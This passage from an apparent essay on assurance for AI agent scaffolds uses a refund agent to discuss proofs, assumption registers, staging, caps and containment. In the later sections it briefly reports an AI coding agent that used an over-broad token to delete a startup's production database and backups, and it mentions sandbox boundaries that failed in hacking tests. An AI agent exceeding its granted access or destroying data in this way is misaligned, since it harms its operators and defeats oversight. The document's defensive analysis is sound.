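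Such estimates expire when a tool changes. Strictly, each new version of the payment provider's software starts again at zero trials. If the provider updates its service weekly and the shop pays 200 refunds a day, no version gets more than 1,400 trials, so the limit never falls below about one in 470, however many years the shop has gone without a failure. Trials of earlier versions are still some evidence if the changes are small, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

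Adversaries make this risk harder to estimate because they choose the inputs. A call that includes the amount twice might never occur in a million ordinary refunds, so testing on ordinary traffic would put the failure rate of A2 near zero. An attacker who finds that call can send it every time. The union bound still applies, since Pr(F2) covers every run that happens, including attacks. But the shop can no longer estimate Pr(F2) from ordinary traffic, because that probability now depends mostly on whether somebody finds the flaw.

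### The probability that a component is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to avoid part of this problem. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two parts, each of which can shut down the reactor. The primary part had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary part was hard-wired and so simple that engineers could plausibly claim it had no design faults.

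Call these parts A and B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which gives

> Pr(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

We can multiply the probabilities here because B's imperfection is a permanent property of B, not an event that occurs on particular demands. Once we know pA, learning that B is flawed doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a part that is only "quasi-perfect".

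Software with a correct proof can still be imperfect because, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, a proof is relative to a specification, which may be flawed. A proof therefore justifies assigning a low pB, but not setting it to zero. They think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for well-analysed software, but admit that nobody has much experience assigning such numbers.

In practice nobody knows pA or pB, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a single probability C, and assume that the system fails for certain if the shared fault exists. With PA and PB as the assessors' estimates,

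> Pr(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + PA × PB

The example uses C = 10^−5, PA = 10^−3 and PB = 10^−2, so the total, C + PA × PB, is 2 × 10^−5. Improving both PA and PB to 10^−4 would reduce their product to 10^−8, but the total would stay at about 10^−5 because of C. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about 10^−4 or 10^−5 for any system, in effect assuming that some doubt about shared causes always remains.

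A shared cause can defeat a backup, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The same mistaken judgment that a computer was healthy disabled both the pumping and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

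For the refund agent, A could be the classifier and B the proved gate, with each expected to stop the same bad requests. Suppose the classifier misses 11% of them, and the shop thinks there is a 5% chance that the gate has a flaw. Multiplying the two gives about 0.55%. But both get the amount from the same parser and the history from the same order record. If the shop puts the chance of a fault there at 1%, the total is about 1.55%, and the shared components account for nearly two-thirds of it. The parts of a scaffold usually share far more than those at Sizewell B, which had very little in common.

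Assessors who would rather state how confident they are can use another rule from Littlewood's work, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that pA is below 10^−4 and 90% confident that pB is, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10^−8. That leaves a 15% chance that the rate is higher, and the rule doesn't limit how much higher.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

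None of these formulas helps the shop find an assumption missing from its list. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a systematic way to search for one. They work with assurance cases, which are structured arguments, built from claims and evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Anyone who writes such a case should also look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the shop claims that the payment tool pays the stated amount, and cites its contract tests. A bank statement showing a duplicate payment would rebut the claim. Learning that the test account runs older software than the live service would undercut the tests as evidence, even if no payment had ever gone wrong.

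The completed case records each defeater and the response to it. Any defeater the team can't resolve becomes a residual doubt, which someone has to accept explicitly before the system goes into use. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that actively searching for defeaters, including by building whole cases for the opposite conclusion, reduces confirmation bias. Confirmation bias is a danger for a team that has just finished a proof.

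*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries the method on a safety case about AI use in cyberattacks. One claim in that case, that monitoring detects all new attacks within a day, had a defeater against it. Under Assurance 2.0 the developer must answer the defeater, reduce the problem or accept the doubt. If the doubt is significant and the developer can't remove it, the case has failed. But Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how large a doubt is too large, so practitioners must set their own thresholds.

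Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for a threshold. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. Each resolved defeater is supposed to raise confidence, but the score doesn't define by how much. It can also mislead, because a team that found three defeaters and resolved them all looks better than one that found 50 and resolved 48, even though the second team probably knows its system better.

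The two approaches complement each other reasonably well. A search for defeaters can find rows missing from the shop's table, and testing can give rough numbers for some of them, but neither can show that the table is complete.

### How much do proofs buy?

Researchers disagree about how much a proof is worth when that list may be incomplete. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are optimistic, though they are writing about systems much more powerful than a refund agent. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of safety. AI would find the proofs, and people would need to understand only the specification and the program that checks the proofs. The paper cites a checker that is only 300 lines long.

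They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough against a capable adversary. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. Passing tests is necessary but can't rule out such a violation. The arithmetic of clean test records supports their point about tests.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about finite states is correct for a system that we have described completely, because one could in principle check every state. It shows that a safe system has a proof, but a system with a proof may still be unsafe because an attacker can use something the description leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this and call for precise models of the hardware and of what an adversary can do. Their research agenda adds tamper detection and trustworthy sensors. There is therefore much more to check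 than a specification and 300 lines of code.

Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 essay prompted the discussion of database bugs described earlier, thinks the items on this list are the hard part. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification on part of its landing computer. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, which means that even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine with a safety proof could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. Checking would require continuous inspection, and a customer using the machine through a remote service can't inspect it.

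The 20% figure depends on hardware such as a parachute and heat shield, so it doesn't transfer to a refund agent. But the shop faces his second question with its payment provider, whose software it can't see or keep at a fixed version.

#### Replies to the sceptics

Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson attacks a claim of zero failures that the programme doesn't need. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows the specification to contain probabilities, so the proof may establish that a harm is unlikely instead of impossible. This answers the complaint about certainty but not the one about the model, because the proved probability may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

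Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit and open to inspection. She recommends the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

In the DNA machine example, the protection depends heavily on which property is checked. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if so. Because the model is cautious, this would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss one of Dickson's cases, in which somebody inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

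In a comment on her post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had something simpler in mind. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would guarantee that the machine makes nothing else. That is much easier to prove, but it leaves the board to decide the biological question of which sequences are harmless. I think the proof would still be worth having, since it would stop people from bypassing the board.

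Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems when arguing that the method is feasible, but current or near-future AI when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann's narrower claim concedes part of this. Hatfield-Dodds also writes that monitoring a running system would be "entirely pointless" if we really had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is wrong for the conditional guarantees in this field, because a monitor can detect when an assumption fails.

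#### Later work

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2023. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. This helps anyone who wants a verified gate, but it hardly affects the dispute, because Dickson had already accepted that AI would help prove theorems. His doubts were about the models and specifications.

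In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. One result is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems in chip design, so this result alone doesn't rule out useful verification.

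Doubts about proofs also come from people who worry about AI. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, a site that warns about superintelligence, answers "No". It argues that a proof might not apply to what an AI does in practice, because we may be wrong about how the world works.

#### A measurement that could decide

The two sides mostly agree on the logic, but they disagree about how often harm comes from a listed assumption and how much harm remains in total, both of which could be measured.

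A fair test would give two groups of teams the same budget to protect similar agents. One group would verify its scaffolds and publish a dated list of assumptions. The other would spend its budget on testing, monitoring and review. Outside attackers would then try to cause harm by any route, and independent judges would trace each successful attack to its cause.

If the verified systems suffered clearly less harm, and nearly all of that harm came from violations of listed assumptions, the advocates would be right. If both groups suffered about the same, the proofs would not have been worth the effort. If the verified systems did better but most of their remaining failures came from outside the list, proofs would reduce risk, but nobody should treat the sum of the listed terms as a bound. The test would have to be fairly large, because by the same arithmetic as for clean test records, judges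 would need to trace 59 successful attacks in a row to listed assumptions before anyone could claim that the lists cover at least 95% of such attacks.

Nobody seems to have run such a test. BenchShield comes closest, since it compared a formal model's predictions with recorded cheating, but it had no comparison group with an equal budget. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project and has offered to bet that somebody will pick a formally verified lock. One reader suggested first defining what counts as picking a lock, and assumed that a robot arm taking the key from his pocket would not count.

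## Limiting the damage when an assumption is false

Until somebody runs such a test, the shop has to launch its refund agent with some assumptions unverified. But it can design the system so that a false assumption does less damage, as long as it keeps track of the new assumptions each safeguard adds.

### Holding an action before it takes effect

Staging means preparing an action in a form that the scaffold can still drop, and releasing it only after a further check. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives the examples of a draft, an uncommitted database transaction and a queued outgoing message.

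Suppose the shop stages every refund by holding it for an hour. If two chat sessions have each allowed a $400 refund on the same order, the check at release can find both, so staging protects the shop when A3 (the recorded order state is current) is false. The hold also gives the shop a second chance to notice a careless approval. Staging gives little protection when A2 (the gate and the tool read the same amount) is false, because the provider reads the amount only after the shop releases the call.

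*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses staging to check a whole task at once. Local changes go into a temporary copy, and outgoing actions wait in an outbox. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, compared with 14 for defences modelled on existing products. The researchers built these workflows around the kind of violation that Cordon looks for, so it would probably do worse on other workflows.

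Staging works only if the scaffold knows which actions to hold. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tried to stop 500 emails whose tasks had failed or been cancelled, while still sending 500 valid ones. When the system held emails until the task was complete, it sent all the valid emails and none of the others. A system that relied on compensating afterwards sent 400 of the unwanted emails, because an email can't be unsent. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool, so that the system didn't hold its messages, 300 unwanted emails were sent.

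The guarantee assumes that every call with an effect passes through a wrapper, that the wrapper describes the effect correctly, and that the surrounding software releases actions in the right order. A wrapper takes only about 17 lines of code per tool, but each one contains a small tool specification that could be false.

The world can also change while an action waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a data snapshot that is ready for release. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change its version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. A guard that compares version numbers would block the release in both cases. The shop should therefore repeat the test s + g ≤ 500 when it releases a refund, and not cancel the refund merely because someone has edited the order.

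One drawback is delay. Another is that the agent only gets an acknowledgement that the refund is queued, so it shouldn't tell the customer that the money has been sent. Some actions can't wait. As *Kairos* points out, if the agent needs the real result of a request, such as the contents of a web page, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out.

### Undoing an action afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed letting agents act first and having people judge the results, which they argue is often easier than judging code in advance. This requires a way to undo reversible actions, and "damage confinement" for the rest.

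GoEX provides an undo in two ways. A model can write the inverse operation, which the system can test on a small copy of the data. Alternatively, a database transaction or version-control system can preserve the earlier state. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the first method gives no guarantee. The second does, but it is slower or takes more storage. A model-written undo also makes a verified scaffold's recovery depend on the model, the component that the scaffold's proof was designed not to rely on.

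Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund fails the last condition as soon as the customer receives the money. It usually fails the second too, because the shop needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back. The shop can only compensate, for example by asking for repayment. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that services return the terms of an undo, including any deadline, with every reply. It notes that some services could undo an action but not the payment for it.

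An undo can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on a colleague's behalf, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The restoration erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions preserved that work in the four trials where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where the edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A test that only compared the restored file with the saved copy would have passed all eight restorations.

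The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which restoring an agent's earlier state repeats an action or revives a permission that should have lapsed. It also finds that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but rarely measure how well they work.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery using simulated business services that carried out an action but lost the confirmation. In the main study, two small models completed 84% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Plain retries duplicated the effect in 53% of trials, and in 66% with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

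Attaching idempotency keys reduced the main study's figure only to 45%, because three of the 12 services recognised them. In a later test with two commercial models, every service recognised repeated calls, and recovery rose to 97% of the trials the agents could otherwise complete, with no duplicates.

When a service failed halfway through a change with several steps, recovery was 0% with keys and 26% when the system checked the service's state before retrying. The shop should therefore focus on preventing duplicate refunds, since repairing a half-finished action is much less reliable.

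A stricter policy is to refuse any action that has no known inverse. Applied without exceptions, it would stop the refund agent from paying anyone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this policy with six models in three kinds of customer service. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. In retail it fell for five of the six models, and for Qwen3.5-27B it dropped from 0.38 to 0.17. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

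### Capping the amount, the rate and the scope

Under the $500 rule, a hijacked agent can pay out up to $100,000 a day. A daily cap would reduce that to $2,000. It would also limit the loss from any misread amount, whatever the cause, but only if the shop enforces the cap at the point of payment.

In the call with two amounts, the gate reads $50 and the tool pays $5,000. If the gate keeps the daily total, it allows 40 such refunds before its count reaches the $2,000 limit, and the shop loses nearly $200,000. A cap at the payment provider blocks the first refund, because $5,000 is over the limit. The gate's cap fails because it relies on A2, which is false in this case.

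If the provider offers no such limit, the shop can pay refunds from a separate account and top it up to $2,000 each morning. That account must have no overdraft or automatic top-up. With either method,

> loss ≤ $2,000 × the number of daily limits used before somebody stops the agent.

A limit that resets at midnight can therefore allow $4,000 to leave within a few minutes.

The cap adds the assumptions that the provider enforces it, that the agent can't raise it, and that no refund bypasses it. How often it blocks legitimate refunds depends on the shop's normal business. With 200 refunds a day averaging $8, the agent pays out $1,600 and the cap rarely matters. If they average $30, the cap stops the agent after 66 refunds. An attacker could also use up the cap early and leave honest customers waiting. Approved refunds above $500 need a separate account with its own limit, because a few of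 them would use up the daily cap.

A rate cap limits the loss that can build up before a monitor detects a fault. If the agent can pay at most $500 in any clock hour and the shop compares its records with the provider's every hour, a fault that the comparison detects can cost at most $1,000 between two checks.

A cap on scope limits the kinds of action an agent can take. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes agents that repair cloud services using only seven types of action, and conventional software validates each action before it runs. The shop could have its provider accept refunds only to the card that paid for the order. The money then couldn't go to a stranger if the account number were rounded. Cordon also limits how many files a task may delete, so a clean-up command can't empty a folder even if it has permission to work there.

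### Narrow credentials and separate backups

Narrow credentials limit the damage when an agent reaches a service by a route that the proof ruled out. A token created to manage web domains let an agent delete PocketOS's production database. The refund agent's key should let it refund existing payments and read their totals, but not pay suppliers, change the cap or create other keys.

GoEX keeps keys in a store on the user's device and releases only those that a task needs. It chooses them by searching the user's prompt for service names. That would be unsafe for the refund agent, because a customer could name any service in a message. Patil and colleagues say that working out the permissions by hand in advance gives stronger security guarantees. The refund agent's job is simple enough for that.

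Narrow keys protect the shop only if the provider enforces their limits and the agent can't find a broader key elsewhere. At PocketOS, the agent found one. Narrow keys also take work to issue and renew, and a legitimate task fails when its key lacks a permission it needs.

Backups limit the damage when an agent can delete more than its operators assumed, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane said PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one call deleted both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway had further copies at another site. The shop should also keep its own copies under a separate account, and no machine the agent can use should hold credentials for that account.

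Relying on backups adds the assumption that they are recent and can be restored, so the shop has to pay for storage and run regular restoration drills. Restoring the order database can also make A3 false. Suppose the shop refunds $400 this morning and then restores last night's copy. The record again shows s = 0, and the gate would allow another $400. The shop should rebuild the totals from the provider's records before the agent resumes.

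### Containment that no approval can switch off

An approval should authorise one action and leave the boundary around the agent unchanged, unlike the "allow" rules in Codex CLI that also turned off its sandbox. Cordon does this by tying each approval to one action, destination and period, without giving the agent any wider authority.

The location of the boundary also matters. Cordon intercepts tool calls, so actions that don't go through a tool call can escape it. *Kairos* holds effects at the edge of an isolated environment, so it covers the agent's actions through any interface. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot in which agents configured computer networks. The interface changed how often the agents succeeded but not how much damage they did to other users, because the underlying network kept those users separate. This is weak evidence, since some settings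 had only four trials.

For the refund agent, the boundary is the provider's cap, the narrow key and a network that reaches only the provider and the shop's own systems. A reviewer can approve a refund but can't change any of these. Only the finance manager can raise the cap, from a machine that the agent can't reach. If A4 (a person read the request and decided to pay it) is false and the reviewer approves everything, the shop can lose no more than the limit on approved refunds.

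Relying on a boundary adds the assumption that it works as configured, which was false in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's hacking tests. The cap is also inflexible. If a product recall requires 100 refunds of $30 in a day, the refunds exceed the cap, and some customers must wait for the finance manager.

### An assumption register for the refund agent

These safeguards add more assumptions, so the shop needs to track them all in one place. The owners, evidence and dates in this example are invented.

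| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Monitor | Expiry | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the tool pays the stated amount, once | Contract tests, including lost replies | Payments engineer | Read back the order total after each refund | 1 day | Stop refunds; look up payments by key |
| A2: the gate and the tool read the same call | Awkward calls sent to both in a test account | Gate engineer | Compare the gate's log with the provider's records hourly | 1 month | Stop refunds; replay logged calls in the test account |
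| A3: the recorded order state is current | Tests with overlapping sessions | Database engineer | Compare s with the provider's total before paying | 3 months | Block the order; rebuild s |
| A4: a person read each approved request and decided to pay it | 59 test requests refused in a row | Customer service manager | Seeded tests, decision times and requests per sitting | 3 months | Hold refunds above $500 for the manager |
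| Every refund passes through the gate | Failed attempts to bypass it | Security engineer | Match every payment to a gate record | 1 month | Revoke the key |
| The order belongs to the customer who is writing | Tests with other customers' order numbers | Gate engineer | Check a weekly sample by hand | 3 months | Require a new login |
| The provider enforces the $2,000 cap | A refused overspend in a test account | Finance manager | Alert at $1,500; check the daily statement | 3 months | Empty the refund account |
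| The key can only refund and read totals | Forbidden operations tried with the key | Security engineer | Review the provider's access log | 3 months | Revoke the key |
| The agent can't reach the backups, and they restore | A restoration drill | Database engineer | Check the age of the latest copy daily | 3 months | Pause the agent; make a new copy |

When an entry expires without new evidence, the shop should treat the assumption as false and take the action in the last column. Otherwise an entry can stay on the list for years without anyone rechecking it.

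The owner also shouldn't be the only person who checks the evidence. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help compile a similar register of how easily the effects of 536 tools can be undone. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, he agreed with the draft on 75 of 148 ratings and put 67 in a more serious class. Some of the disagreements came from unclear definitions, which a second reader can also expose.

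Four events should reopen entries before they expire:

- **A new tool version** reopens A1 and A2, along with any description that staging relies on. Hashes reveal a change in a pinned tool but not in a remote provider's software, which is why A1 expires daily.
- **A new credential** reopens the entries on keys, backups and routes around the gate, even if someone created it for an unrelated job.
- **A new model** doesn't affect the theorem, which already allows any output. But it may propose calls that the earlier tests never tried, or send reviewers more convincing requests. The UndoBench results also show that a newer model can duplicate actions more often than an older one.
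- **A change in approval load** reopens A4, because a catch rate measured at 12 requests a day may not hold at 50. The shop could set the trigger at a 25% rise in requests per reviewer.

While an entry is open, the shop can lower the daily cap to $500 and stage every refund. The finance manager should restore the old limit only after the owner supplies new evidence.
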